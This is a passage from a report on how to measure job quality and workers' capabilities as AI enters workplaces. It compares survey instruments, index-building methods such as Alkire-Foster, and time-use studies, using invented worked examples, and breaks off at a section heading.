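The ICECAP-A also may not measure capabilities at all. "I can have a lot of enjoyment" is a statement about opportunity, but few people will distinguish the enjoyment they could have from the enjoyment they do have. The Institute for the Future of Work concedes that the five items come very close to measuring functionings. It also cites a finding by Hareth Al-Janabi, who helped create the questionnaire, that people do report capabilities and functionings differently. Even so, Xia and colleagues conclude that researchers need a capability measure designed for work.

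### The Capability Set for Work Questionnaire

A Dutch team, Abma, Brouwer and colleagues (2016), developed a questionnaire about what workers value and can achieve in their jobs, described in *The capability set for work*. They interviewed 14 people about what they value in work, searched the research literature, and settled on seven values at a meeting of researchers. For each value, workers answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 5: whether it is important to them, whether their job offers enough opportunities for it, and whether they achieve it. A value belongs to the worker's capability set only if all three answers are 4 or 5.

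*Appendix 2.1 Capability Set for Work Questionnaire (CSWQ)* gives examples to help people interpret the values. Involvement in decisions, for instance, can mean that others listen to you in team meetings, and a valuable contribution is something you would proudly talk about at a family party.

Here are invented answers from Joel, a month before his council introduced the note-taking software and a year later. The three numbers are his ratings of importance, opportunity and achievement.

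| Work value | Before | In his set? | After | In his set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using knowledge and skills | 5, 4, 4 | Yes | 5, 3, 3 | No |
| Developing knowledge and skills | 4, 3, 3 | No | 4, 4, 4 | Yes |
| Involvement in important decisions | 4, 4, 4 | Yes | 4, 2, 2 | No |
| Meaningful contacts at work | 5, 3, 3 | No | 5, 4, 4 | Yes |
| Setting own goals | 4, 4, 4 | Yes | 3, 2, 2 | No |
| Earning a good income | 4, 3, 3 | No | 4, 3, 3 | No |
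| Contributing something valuable | 5, 5, 4 | Yes | 5, 5, 4 | Yes |

His set shrinks from four values to three, which understates the change because he lost three values and gained two. He spends less time typing and more with families, and the council paid for training. But the software now determines what goes in the notes, nobody consulted him about it, and his manager sets the number of visits. The council could restore much of what he lost, and keep the time the software saves, by letting him edit the risk section.

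Requiring all three answers to be 4 or 5 means that drops of the same size can have different effects. Joel's fall from 4 to 3 on using his skills removes that value from his set, while a fall from 5 to 4 on his contribution would have changed nothing. Some researchers avoid this by averaging. *Sustainable employability and work engagement* uses the mean of all 21 answers, which for Joel falls from 3.90 to 3.57. Averaging has a worse flaw, because it counts a higher importance rating as an improvement. If Joel became angry about the lack of consultation and raised the importance of decisions from 4 to 5, his average would rise by 0.05 even though he had no more say than before.

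The results should therefore include the answers on opportunity alone, for the workers who consider each value important. In the Dutch survey of about 1,200 workers, 69.5% had the use of knowledge and skills in their capability set, compared with 43% for a good income and 41% for involvement in important decisions. Workers with more of the seven values in their set also tended to rate their ability to work and their performance higher, with correlations of about 0.3. The link with sickness absence was much weaker.

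*The Relevance of the Capability Approach to Work and Employment* compares Dutch workers with teachers in Namibia, nurses and teachers in South Africa, and hospitality workers in Jamaica. In every group, at least 69% considered each of the seven values important. The groups differed far more in what their jobs allowed than in what they valued. Among the South African emergency nurses, 85% thought a good income important, but only 26% said their job offered enough opportunity to earn one.

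The newest study of this kind, Hattingh, Barnard and Coxen's *Emergency medical services personnel's work capability sets* (2026), covers 197 ambulance and other emergency medical staff in South Africa. It sorted them statistically into groups with weak (48%), constrained (30%) and robust (22%) capability sets. Contributing something valuable was among the weakest values, which is striking for people who save lives. The groups differed in autonomy and support from colleagues, but not significantly in emotional demands or work pressure. If the link is causal, an employer who introduces AI into a hard job should worry more about taking away discretion than about adding pressure. But the study surveyed staff only once, and people with more opportunities may simply find their colleagues more helpful.

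### Options outside the job

Neither questionnaire measures whether workers could leave their jobs, which often determines how bad a poor job is for them. Stephens (2023), in *The quality of work (QoW) towards a capability theory*, argues that job quality indices should cover what people could achieve outside their current work and the conversion factors that affect what they get out of it. Without these, an index cannot show who has been forced into the worst jobs.

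Two people might deliver parcels for the same company, on routes planned by the same software. One is a retired teacher with a pension and a paid-off house who likes the exercise. The other has three children, no savings and no qualifications that local employers want. They would get the same score on an index that covers only the job. In *The Intrinsic Role of Work to Wellbeing*, Stephens (2024) adds that choice also gives workers power within the job. The teacher can tell the manager that the route is impossible, because losing the work would not ruin her.

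In *Work Quality and Wider Circumstances of UK Workers*, Stephens (2025) tested the argument using Understanding Society, a British survey that returns to the same households over many years. The survey has no direct questions about capabilities, so Stephens used home ownership, assets, skills and social connections as indicators of outside options. For conversion factors, Stephens used health problems, disabilities and commitments such as caring for relatives. The data contain 108,973 observations of people in work between 2012 and 2021.

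Stephens's *Work and wellbeing in modern Britain* (2024) combines measures of job quality and of workers' choices, and the results look worse than those for job quality alone. More than one in ten British workers were near the bottom on both. People in the lowest-quality jobs also tended to have the heaviest commitments outside work. When Stephens adjusted for these commitments, much as statisticians adjust a household's income for the number of people in it, the gaps by gender and ethnicity widened. Some workers in poor jobs had plenty of alternatives, though, and for them a poor job may be a reasonable choice at that point in their lives, as it is for the retired teacher.

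Stephens's indicators are good at identifying people with savings or qualifications to fall back on, but they would be slow to reflect AI's effects on a whole occupation. If every insurer adopts machine translation, the Basel translator has fewer jobs to move to, but none of the indicators changes because she still has her degree, her skills and her flat.

In the survey behind the Pissarides Review, fewer than half of workers agreed that it is easy to find the jobs they want locally, while 26% disagreed and 28% were unsure. A study of AI could ask workers directly whether they could find similar work within three months, with a similar say over how to do it. Because people may misjudge the market, researchers should compare the answers with local job advertisements, including how many now require the use of AI.

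### Who decides what belongs on the list

Sen and Nussbaum disagree about who should choose the capabilities that matter. Nussbaum proposed ten that every life with dignity requires, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. Sen thinks the list should depend on the situation and that the people it covers should help write it. A fixed list makes comparisons possible and protects people who have learned to expect little, because their low expectations cannot remove an item. A list written with the people it covers is more likely to include what they care about.

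Most work questionnaires follow Sen in principle, but the consultation behind them can be limited. Abma and colleagues recruited their 14 interviewees through a local newspaper in the Netherlands, and only five were employees. The others were self-employed, had retired, or had retired early and gone back to paid work. That sample suited a study of why people keep working into old age, but it is a weak basis for deciding what matters to a call-centre worker whose calls are all monitored by software. The seven values do not include privacy, job security or working hours. The high importance ratings in Namibia and Jamaica don't show whether the list is complete, because people rated only the values on it.

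Researchers have not agreed on a better list. *Work and Employment in the Capability Approach* (2025), a call for papers from the HDCA, an association of capability scholars, still sought common ground on which functionings to choose. A workable compromise is to keep the seven values, so that results remain comparable, and add two or three from interviews with the workers concerned. The three-question format makes this easy. For Joel, one addition could be "being able to refuse or change what the AI produces". He would be asked whether this matters to him, whether his job allows it, and whether he manages to do it.

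### Whether a survey can observe an option nobody takes

An unused capability is hard to observe, because it concerns what would happen if the person tried to use it. The Dutch questionnaire avoids this problem by counting a value only if the worker achieves it, so it can't distinguish workers who choose not to pursue a value from workers who are unable to. Suppose Amina thinks that learning new skills is important, and her council offers courses, but this year she prefers to spend the time with her newborn son. She has the capability in Sen's sense. But she would have to answer that she is not achieving it, so the questionnaire leaves the value out of her set, as it would if the council had offered no courses.

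People may also find it hard to distinguish opportunity from achievement. In the survey of Dutch workers by Abma and colleagues, the average answers to the two questions differed by at most about 0.1 points on each of the seven values. It seems more likely that many of these workers judge the opportunity by whether they achieved the result than that they take nearly every opportunity they have. Among the South African emergency nurses, more people said they earned a good income (32%) than said their job gave them enough opportunity to (26%), which is odd unless some of them were counting other earnings.

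Questions about specific events help here, as they do with consultation. Joel probably can't say how free he is in general to depart from the software, but he can say whether he has ever tried, what happened, and what happened to colleagues who did. His council's records can show how many drafts staff rejected in a year and how many times managers approved requests to change the risk section. If nobody has ever switched the system off, it could be because everyone likes it or because nobody dares, so researchers also have to ask staff what they think would happen if they did.

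### Following the same workers

Neither the British survey of technology and capabilities nor the South African study questioned the same people twice, so they can't show whether anyone's freedom grew or shrank after a new system arrived. *Measuring sustainable employability* tests whether answers to the Dutch questionnaire predict the same people's later engagement, performance and job satisfaction, but it doesn't examine how a new technology changes those answers. Understanding Society has followed British households for much longer, and the New Economics Foundation's *The good work effect* (2026) used it to study whether poor jobs pushed people out of employment between 2012 and 2025. However, that survey doesn't include the capability questions. Adding the seven questions on opportunity, and one on whether the employer requires the use of AI, would take perhaps two minutes of an interview.

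Following the same workers over time would also make it possible to correct for lowered hopes, which can hide a loss here as they did for the medical secretary. Researchers could count the values that a worker considers important but whose opportunity or achievement falls short. Joel had three of these before the software came (developing skills, contacts and income) and three afterwards (using skills, decisions and income), so the count stayed the same. But setting his own goals is missing from the later three only because its importance to him fell from 4 to 3 after he lost the chance to do it. If researchers score his later answers using the importance he gave each value at the start, the count rises to four. He may have sincerely changed his mind about goals, and then the higher count would overstate his loss, so both are worth publishing.

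## Combining indicators into a job quality index

A thorough survey of job quality collects dozens of answers from each worker, and few people will read a separate result for each question. Researchers therefore often combine the answers into an index, a single score for the whole job or for one part of it. An index is easy to report, but a gain in one feature of the job can cancel out a loss in another. This is a particular problem when measuring the effects of AI, which can shorten a worker's hours while taking away most of her decisions.

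An index called a "job quality index" may measure only income. The University at Buffalo's *U.S. Private Sector Job Quality Index (JQI)* (2026), which stood at 84.17 for June 2026, is based only on the share of non-supervisory jobs that pay less than the average weekly income for such jobs, and it rises when that share falls. The university can update it every month, more often than any survey of working conditions. But if the Basel translator worked in the United States, her move from translating to post-editing would not change the index.

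### What the main systems cover

The OECD's 2014 job quality framework has three parts. Earnings quality covers how high and how unequal pay is. Labour market security covers the risk of unemployment and the benefits that cushion it. The working environment covers the demands of a job and the resources workers have to meet them, including autonomy and opportunities to learn. The OECD reports the three parts separately and does not combine them into one index.

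Eurofound scores jobs on seven indices, each from 0 to 100, and does not combine them. Its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* gives the newest results, from 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. The skills and discretion index measures both autonomy and skill use, covering training, complex tasks, choice of methods and influence over decisions. The social environment index covers many aspects of dignity, including whether the boss respects the worker as a person and explains decisions that affect her work.

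Eurofound's survey covers purpose, but none of its seven job quality indices includes it. In 2024, 85% of EU workers found their work useful always or most of the time, and 83% had the feeling of work well done. The survey also covers ethical coherence, and 44% of workers never do things at work that they disapprove of, while 30% do so at least sometimes. According to Eurofound's *Towards better jobs*, the indices include only job features with a proven causal effect on well-being. A feeling of usefulness is a worker's response to the job rather than a feature of it, which is presumably why Eurofound reports it separately.

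The American Job Quality Study sorts its questions into five dimensions: finances, safety and respect at work, chances to develop, influence over decisions, and how work is organised, including autonomy. Unlike the OECD and Eurofound, Gallup and its partners combine these into a single overall judgement of each job.

| | Autonomy | Skill use | Dignity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes, in the working environment | Opportunities to learn | Social support only | No |
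| Eurofound | Yes, in skills and discretion | Yes, in the same index | Respect, reasons, abuse and discrimination | In the survey, but not in an index |
| American study | One question, among others on schedules and pace | Learning, training and variety | Respect, discrimination and bullying | No |

Eurofound and Gallup both ask workers whether software monitors them, but neither includes the answers in its scores. If the translator's employer started timing how long she spends on each sentence, her scores would change only if her answers to other questions also changed, such as those about respect or pace.

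### Rising scores and falling influence in Europe

Since 2010, Eurofound's scores for working time, the physical environment, career prospects, and skills and discretion have all improved. The earnings index is not comparable over time. Work intensity and the social environment have become slightly worse, but changes this small deserve little weight. Eurofound described the social environment as marginally better than in 2010 in its first findings, from September 2025, and as slightly worse in its fuller report of April 2026. An average for all workers can also combine opposite trends, as with work intensity, which has worsened for women and improved for men.

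The skills and discretion index is the one to watch for effects of AI. It rose from about 53 in 2010 to 62 in 2024, but Eurofound warns that the rise hides some worrying changes. Workers use and develop their skills more, and more of them get training. However, employers consult them less, they are less involved in improving how work is organised, and they can apply their own ideas less often. A reader who saw only the index would wrongly conclude that workers had gained influence.

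The rise is even harder to interpret because of how Eurofound builds the index. The three questions closest to autonomy ask whether workers can choose the order, methods and speed of their tasks. Eurofound has changed the answer scale for these questions, so we can't use the nine-point rise to judge whether that freedom has changed. The 2024 index also gives a job credit if the worker uses a computer or smartphone at least a quarter of the time. If a warehouse gives its pickers a device that tells them which shelf to go to next, the index could credit them with more demanding work just as they lose the freedom to plan their own route.

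Eurofound's decision not to combine the seven indices therefore solves only part of the problem, because each of the seven is already a combination.

### The American scoring rule

Gallup and its partners set a threshold for each of the five dimensions:

- Financial well-being requires a full-time worker to earn at least $5,287.50 a month (three times the federal poverty level for a family of two), have some paid time off and feel secure in the job. The rules for part-time workers are looser.
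- Workplace culture and safety requires that workers feel safe, respected and supported, and that nobody discriminates against them or bullies them.
- Growth and development requires opportunities for promotion, training or mentoring in the past year, and a job that allows people to learn new things.
- Agency and voice requires workers to have nearly as much influence over pay, conditions and new technology as they think they should, a measure that can improve when they lower their hopes.
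- Work structure and autonomy requires a predictable schedule, fairly stable hours, freedom to decide how to do the work, varied tasks, enough time and a sustainable pace.

Each job scores 1 (high), 2 (medium) or 3 (low) on every dimension, and its overall score is the unweighted average. A job with an average below 1.67 counts as a "quality job" unless it scores 3 for financial well-being.

A hypothetical paralegal is well paid and chooses how she prepares contracts. Her firm then introduces an AI system that drafts the contracts, assigns her the next one to check, and sets a time limit for each. She loses her choice of method, most of the variety in her work, and control over her pace.

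| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Financial well-being | 1 | 1 |
| Workplace culture and safety | 1 | 1 |
| Growth and development | 2 | 2 |
| Agency and voice | 1 | 1 |
| Work structure and autonomy | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.6 |

She still has a quality job, although her score on the dimension that includes autonomy has fallen as far as it can. If her pay had collapsed instead, the average would also have been 1.6, but the exception for financial well-being would have disqualified the job. Gallup makes this exception because it considers money so important to overall job quality. That is reasonable, but the headline figure therefore treats a severe loss of pay very differently from a severe loss of autonomy.

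With five whole-number scores, an average below 1.67 means a total of 8 or less. A loss of autonomy that moves the score from 1 to 3 adds two points, so it disqualifies only jobs that had a total of 7 or 8. The paralegal's total was 6, so her job stayed in the "quality" group. Jobs with a total of 9 or more are already outside that group, so further declines in them cannot lower the share. The headline figure therefore misses losses of autonomy in both the best jobs and the worst. Peck (2026), in *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs*, reports that AI use is more common in the better jobs that graduates usually hold. These jobs are the most likely to stay in the "quality" group after a loss of autonomy.

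The dimension also mixes autonomy with schedules. Of its twelve survey items, only one covers freedom to decide how to do the work, and most of the others concern hours. In 2025, 71% of employees had that freedom, while 62% lacked a stable and predictable schedule. Because these figures add up to 133%, at least 33% of employees had both freedom over method and an unstable schedule. A shop assistant with unpredictable shifts may already score 3, in which case losing her discretion would not change her score. If new software fixes her shifts a month ahead but also tells her what to do all day, her score could improve.

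Gallup's 2025 report also describes the rule as meeting minimum thresholds on at least three dimensions. If only a score of 1 meets the threshold, this version can give a different result from the averaging rule. A job with scores of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3 meets three thresholds but fails the averaging rule because its average is 1.8. A job with scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 meets only two thresholds but passes the averaging rule with an average of 1.6. An employer who wants to compare its staff with the national figure should use the average, because Gallup's detailed account of the calculation uses it.

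### What the American results show

Gallup surveyed 17,874 workers between January and March 2026 and found that 41% had quality jobs. Peck describes this as unchanged from 2025, although Gallup's 2025 report gave 40%. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the difference is not meaningful.

The classification seems to capture something workers care about. In 2025, 58% of employees in quality jobs rated their job satisfaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 23% of other employees. When Gallup and its partners followed up with the same people a year later, 15% of those who had been in non-quality jobs were working for a different employer, compared with 8% of those who had been in quality jobs. Age may explain part of this gap, because the youngest workers are less likely to have quality jobs and also change employers more often.

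A steady 41% could mean that little has changed, or that many workers have gained quality jobs while as many have lost them. The study can distinguish the two because it surveys many of the same people each year. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Beyond the paycheck* (2026), the data are public and a third wave will follow in 2027. Other researchers can therefore recalculate the results under a different rule, for instance by separating the question on freedom over work methods from the questions on schedules, or by letting a low score on that question disqualify a job, as low pay does now.

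### Counting deprivations with the Alkire-Foster method

Researchers can count how many things are wrong with each person's job instead of averaging scores. Sabina Alkire and James Foster published this method in 2011 to measure poverty, because a family can have enough income and still lack schooling or decent housing. *The Quality of Employment (QoE) in Nine Latin American Countries*, by Sehnbruch, González and colleagues, applies it to jobs.

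The method uses two kinds of cutoff. Researchers first set a minimum for each indicator, and a worker below it is "deprived" on that indicator. Each indicator has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A worker's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which she is deprived. The other cutoff sets how high that score must be for her to count as having a poor job. Three figures then describe the whole group:

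- H is the share of workers who have poor jobs.
- A is the average deprivation score among those workers, which measures how bad the poor jobs are.
- H × A combines the two, and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose five people answer complaints for an energy supplier. A survey scores their pay, hours, autonomy and skill use from 0 to 10. Each indicator has a weight of 0.25, and anyone who scores below 5 on an indicator is deprived on it. A worker with a deprivation score of at least 0.5 has a poor job. The supplier then buys an AI system that plans the rota and drafts the replies. Ines and Ruth run the system, and Marek, Dev and Carla check its drafts. Each cell lists the scores for pay, hours, autonomy and skill use, in that order.

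| Worker | Scores before | Deprivation before | Scores after | Deprivation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7, 6, 7, 7 | 0 | 7, 9, 8, 8 | 0 |
| Ruth | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0 |
| Marek | 6, 4, 6, 6 | 0.25 | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 0.50 |
| Dev | 6, 6, 5, 6 | 0 | 6, 8, 4, 4 | 0.50 |
| Carla | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 0.50 | 4, 6, 4, 4 | 0.75 |

The simple average of all twenty scores rises from 6.2 to 6.4, so the supplier could announce that job quality has improved. The average rose because everyone's hours improved and Ines and Ruth gained a lot, which outweighed the losses of the other three. But H × A also rose, from 0.10 to 0.35. Before the change, only Carla had a poor job, so H was 20% and A was 0.50. Afterwards Marek, Dev and Carla all have poor jobs, so H is 60% and A is about 0.58, the average of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75.

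Researchers can also split H × A by indicator. Each indicator's contribution is its weight multiplied by the share of all workers who have a poor job and are deprived on that indicator. Three of the five workers now have poor jobs and little autonomy, so autonomy contributes 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Skill use also contributes 0.15, and pay contributes 0.05. Before the change, pay and hours each contributed 0.05, while autonomy and skill use contributed nothing. The supplier can see that the new problem is low autonomy and skill use, since pay contributes the same as before.

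The method also avoids the Job Diagnostic Survey's problem with multiplying ratings. Researchers only need to know whether an answer is above or below the cutoff, so renumbering the answers does not change the result.

A cutoff leaves most changes unrecorded, however, as with the British figure for high task discretion. Dev's fall from 5 to 4 on autonomy counted in full, but a fall from 8 to 5 for Ruth would not have counted. The average for each indicator should therefore appear beside H and A.

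Building an index also requires choosing cutoffs. Sehnbruch and colleagues point out that in measuring poverty, almost everyone agrees that more schooling and better health are preferable, but there is no such agreement about jobs. A student may want a short contract and a parent a permanent one, and some people would rather be self-employed than have a formal contract with social insurance. Sehnbruch and colleagues therefore prioritize objective conditions, such as whether a worker has a contract, contributes to social security and works safely, whatever the worker prefers. Their extreme example is the 33 Chilean miners trapped underground for 69 days in 2010, who had known that the mine was unsafe and had accepted the risk for higher wages.

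Objective conditions are a poor guide to autonomy, because only the worker knows how much say she has in practice. The answer options in the British task discretion questions provide a natural cutoff that most readers will understand. An employee counts as deprived of autonomy if she reports "not much" or "not much at all" influence over how she does her work.

The Latin American index covers income, job stability and working conditions. It relies on household surveys, which record little about what people do at work, so it leaves out autonomy, dignity and purpose. Researchers could add these wherever a survey includes questions about them, but the same people have to answer all the questions used in the index.

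### Choosing the weights

The finding that jobs on the complaints desk got worse depends on the equal weights. Suppose a union and a ministry agree that pay and hours matter most, and give them 0.4 each, leaving 0.1 each for autonomy and skill use. The second cutoff stays at half the total weight. Before the change, Carla scores 0.8 and Marek 0.4, so only Carla has a poor job and H × A is 0.16. Afterwards, Carla scores 0.6 and Marek and Dev score 0.2 each, so hers is still the only poor job and H × A falls to 0.12. With these weights, the same answers show an improvement.

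The effect of equal weights depends on how researchers group the questions. Eurofound's earlier system, which Parent Thirion describes, reduced the seven indices to four. One of these, intrinsic job quality, gave a quarter of its weight to skill use and discretion, so a 20-point fall there would have lowered intrinsic job quality by 5 points. In an equal average of today's seven indices, the same fall would lower the result by about 3 points. In the American study, autonomy, schedules, variety and pace together make up a fifth of the total.

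Researchers could base the weights on what workers say they value, but workers value different things. In Eurofound's 2024 survey, 71% of workers named a working environment that is safe for mental and physical health as one of the most important aspects of work. Among the self-employed, 73% said the same of using their own initiative. Gallup gives the example of a young adult who wants to learn and a single parent of four who needs predictable shifts. Partly because of such differences, Gallup's thresholds describe a minimum and not an ideal job.

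Workers may also stop valuing what they have lost, so it is safer to set the weights before the new system is introduced. Researchers can then repeat the calculation with two or three other sets of weights and report whether the conclusion changes. At the complaints desk it does change, and the supplier's staff deserve to know that before anyone tells them their jobs have got better or worse.

### One number or a dashboard

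The alternative to an index is a dashboard, which presents several indicators side by side. Sehnbruch and colleagues think that dashboards have slowed progress in measuring job quality. Their main evidence is the history of "decent work", a goal that the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted around the turn of the century. In 2003 Bescond proposed averaging seven indicators, but only three of the 40 countries in the study had data on all of them. In 2008 a meeting of experts proposed 52 indicators, which each country could compile as its data allowed. Countries could follow their own progress, but nobody could compare them, and few people could explain a method with 52 parts. The ILO published a series of country reports, the last of which covered Pakistan and appeared in 2014.

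Sehnbruch and colleagues make the stronger argument that national percentages do not show whether the same people have several problems at once. In each of two regions, half the workers could have low pay and half could have little autonomy. If the same workers have both problems in the first region, the other half have neither. In the second region, every worker could have exactly one. A dashboard of percentages would be identical for both regions. With the Alkire-Foster method, if one deprivation is enough to count a worker as deprived, the share of workers who are deprived (H) is 50% in the first region and 100% in the second. The average share of deprivations among those workers (A) is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The product of H and A is 0.5 in both regions, so they have to be reported separately to show the difference.

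Eurofound does not publish a single index because its seven dimensions of job quality involve trade-offs and "do not necessarily move together in the same direction" (*Jobs, jobs, jobs*). A nurse may have useful work, good colleagues and exhausting shifts. An average would give her about the same score as someone whose job is mediocre in every respect, although the two need quite different things from their employers.

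Politics also makes a dashboard easier to agree on than a single index. The ILO answers to governments, employers and unions, which often want different things from a definition of a good job. Within the EU, wages and non-standard contracts have been the most contentious questions, according to research that Sehnbruch and colleagues cite. Anyone who calculates an index has to decide how much a temporary contract lowers the score. A dashboard can report the share of temporary contracts separately and let each side interpret it.

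As a compromise, Eurofound used its 2015 survey to group jobs with similar scores on the seven indices into five profiles, with names such as "high flying", "smooth running" and "active manual". The profiles show combinations of good and bad features that an average would hide, and there are few enough to remember. They are less useful for tracking AI's effects, because a job can lose a lot of autonomy without moving to another profile, and the groups may change when researchers repeat the analysis with new data.

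Researchers can resolve much of the dispute by publishing the separate indicators along with the index. H × A breaks down exactly into its indicators, so one survey can supply both. Which to present first should depend on who will use the results. A ministry with money to train 10,000 workers needs to find the people who have several problems at once, and counting each person's problems is the best way to do it. The energy supplier needs the separate indicators to see what to change. It can leave the rota alone, since everyone's hours improved, and ask Marek, Dev and Carla which replies they would rather write themselves.

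## Tracking which tasks AI takes over

A job quality index can show that a job has got worse without showing which tasks made the difference. This matters with AI because the software usually takes over some tasks and leaves the rest. Two people can each save eight hours a week, but one loses work she enjoyed and the other loses paperwork. An employer who counts only the hours saved would rate both cases as equally successful.

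### Weighting hours by fulfilment

Two economists at the Bank of Korea, Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, offer a way to tell such cases apart. They multiply the hours a worker spends on each task by how fulfilling she finds it, and add up the results:

total fulfilment = (hours on task 1 × its rating) + (hours on task 2 × its rating) + …

The ratings measure something close to task meaningfulness, not the meaningfulness of the whole job.

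Suppose the grant writer at the cancer charity works 40 hours a week. On a scale from 0 to 1, she rates drafting applications 0.8, administration 0.3, and checking 0.4. The table shows her hours now and in two possible futures. In one, AI halves the time she spends drafting, and she has to spend the eight hours saved checking its drafts. In the other, AI halves the time she spends on administration, and she spends the eight hours saved drafting.

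| | Rating | Hours now | AI halves drafting | AI halves administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 0.8 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Administration | 0.3 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Checking | 0.4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Total fulfilment | | 20.8 | 17.6 | 24.8 |
| Average per hour | | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

AI saves her eight hours on a task in both futures, but her average falls in one and rises in the other.

Suh and Oh's formula is a sum, although they also call it a time-weighted average. The two rise and fall together if working hours stay the same, but can move in opposite directions if hours change. If AI halved the grant writer's administrative work and she worked eight fewer hours, her total would fall from 20.8 to 18.4 while her average rose from 0.52 to 0.575. Few people would call the lower total a loss, since the hours she gave up were her dullest. Suh and Oh count leisure as a separate benefit,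 so a study should publish the total, the average and the hours.

The ratings can change too. Girletti's linguists enjoyed correcting machine translations much less than translating, and the grant writer might feel the same about drafting with AI. If her rating for drafting dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 in the second future, her average would be 0.44 instead of 0.62, no better than in the first. Researchers therefore need to collect both the hours and the ratings again after people start using the software.

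A simple sum also treats the twenty-fourth hour of drafting as equal to the first. This can be wrong, as with the customer service staff who lost their chance to catch their breath when they lost their easy requests. One remedy is to ask people how they would like to divide their week. *Time Warp* (2025) did this with software developers and found that the further their actual week was from their ideal one, the lower their satisfaction and self-rated productivity were.

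### What Korean workers did with the time they saved

Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers online in May and June 2025. Of these, 51.8% had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and said whether each gave them "personal fulfillment or a sense of achievement". AI users also reported how much their weekly hours on each task had changed, and estimated their current output, taking their output before AI as 100.

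Among people who had used AI in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. However, 54.1% of them saved no time at all, according to The Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work*. The largest savings were in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%) and in preparing teaching materials (9.8%). Ten of the 156 tasks took longer with AI, mainly physical coordination and handling customer complaints. Less experienced workers saved more time, which may add to the risk that they never learn the skills themselves (never-skilling).

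A single task accounted for about 70% of the typical user's saved time. Researchers with room for only a few survey questions could therefore learn a lot by asking which task has shrunk most and how fulfilling it was.

The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so workers who saved a lot of time did not report larger gains in output than those who saved little. This does not mean that output stayed the same. Some people may use AI to write twelve reports instead of ten in the same hours, while others write the same ten in fewer hours. A mixture of such people can easily produce a correlation near zero. So can poor memory, because random errors in either answer weaken any correlation. Of all users, 36.1% said that their output had fallen, and about 40% of these said they were not yet used to the tools.

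Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as idle time at work, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time. That rise seems too small to support the conclusion. If a user is active for 90% of her time at work and spends all of a 3.8% time saving idle, her idle share rises by about 3.4 points. A 1.3-point rise would then account for only about 40% of the saving, and the rest may have gone into shorter days. The 1.3-point figure would fit the conclusion much better if it described the whole workforce, whose working time fell by 1.4%.

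Idle time can still make a job better. Among users whose output changed by the same amount, those who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in satisfaction. The effect is small, though. The average time saving of 3.8% goes with a rise of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to +5.

The results on fulfilment are the most useful for judging job quality. The share of time workers spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. When Suh and Oh considered time and tasks together, they found that relatively few workers were clearly better off.

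The survey did not show who decided how to fill the saved hours, but one finding hints that this matters. The central bank's later report on the same data found that output did rise among the self-employed, professionals and heavy AI users, according to Kim, in *Bank of Korea report*. The bank attributes the rise in the first two groups to stronger incentives and more autonomy. Only 9.6% of Korean companies had adopted AI by 2024, so many employees were probably using it on their own initiative and could keep the time they saved. Once employers know about the savings, they may fill the time with more work. Oh told reporters that the use of saved time would become an important issue for companies if the savings grew from an hour and a half to five or ten hours. That may happen soon, because AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in mid-2025.

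### When people misremember their hours

The Korean results depend on workers remembering how long their tasks took before AI, which for some of them was more than two years earlier. People are poor at this even over a few hours. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%.

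People can also underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's result with a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers in that trial finished a standard task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Researchers therefore can't apply one correction to all self-reports.

This kind of mistake distorts the fulfilment measure. Suppose the grant writer thinks AI has cut her drafting from 16 hours to 8, with the difference going to checking, when it has really cut her drafting only to 12. Her actual average is 0.48, but the average calculated from her answers is 0.44, which doubles the apparent loss.

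METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down is out of date, because the tools have improved a lot since early 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) judged from conversations with participants that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did a year earlier. But its new experiment could not measure the gain reliably, because many programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and because METR could not accurately time tasks for people who ran several AI agents at once. The timing problem will affect more and more surveys. If one agent drafts a grant application while another fills in a budget and the grant writer checks a third document, it is unclear how many hours she has spent drafting. The sensible rule is to count the task that has her attention, which here is checking.

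Questions about a fixed list of old tasks would also miss new work that AI adds, so the list needs a line for tasks the worker did not do before. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers that distinguished the extra value people create with AI from the extra speed. A researcher may use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken her days by hand. If she would never have built it by hand, AI has not freed those days for other work, and it has added an hour of new work to her week.

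For some tasks, software records can replace workers' recall of how they spent their time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a field experiment that used email and meeting records to measure the effect of an AI assistant in office programs. Workers with access to the assistant spent less time on email, including outside their normal hours, while their time in recurring meetings did not change. Such records are more accurate than recall, but they cover only what happens on screen and don't show whether workers welcomed the drop in email time. Collecting them is also a form of monitoring, which can make a job worse.

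People can more easily say how they spent yesterday than how their week has changed since 2022. If a survey asks how they spent the previous day, once before the new software arrives and again a year later, they don't have to estimate the change from memory.

### Which tasks workers would hand over

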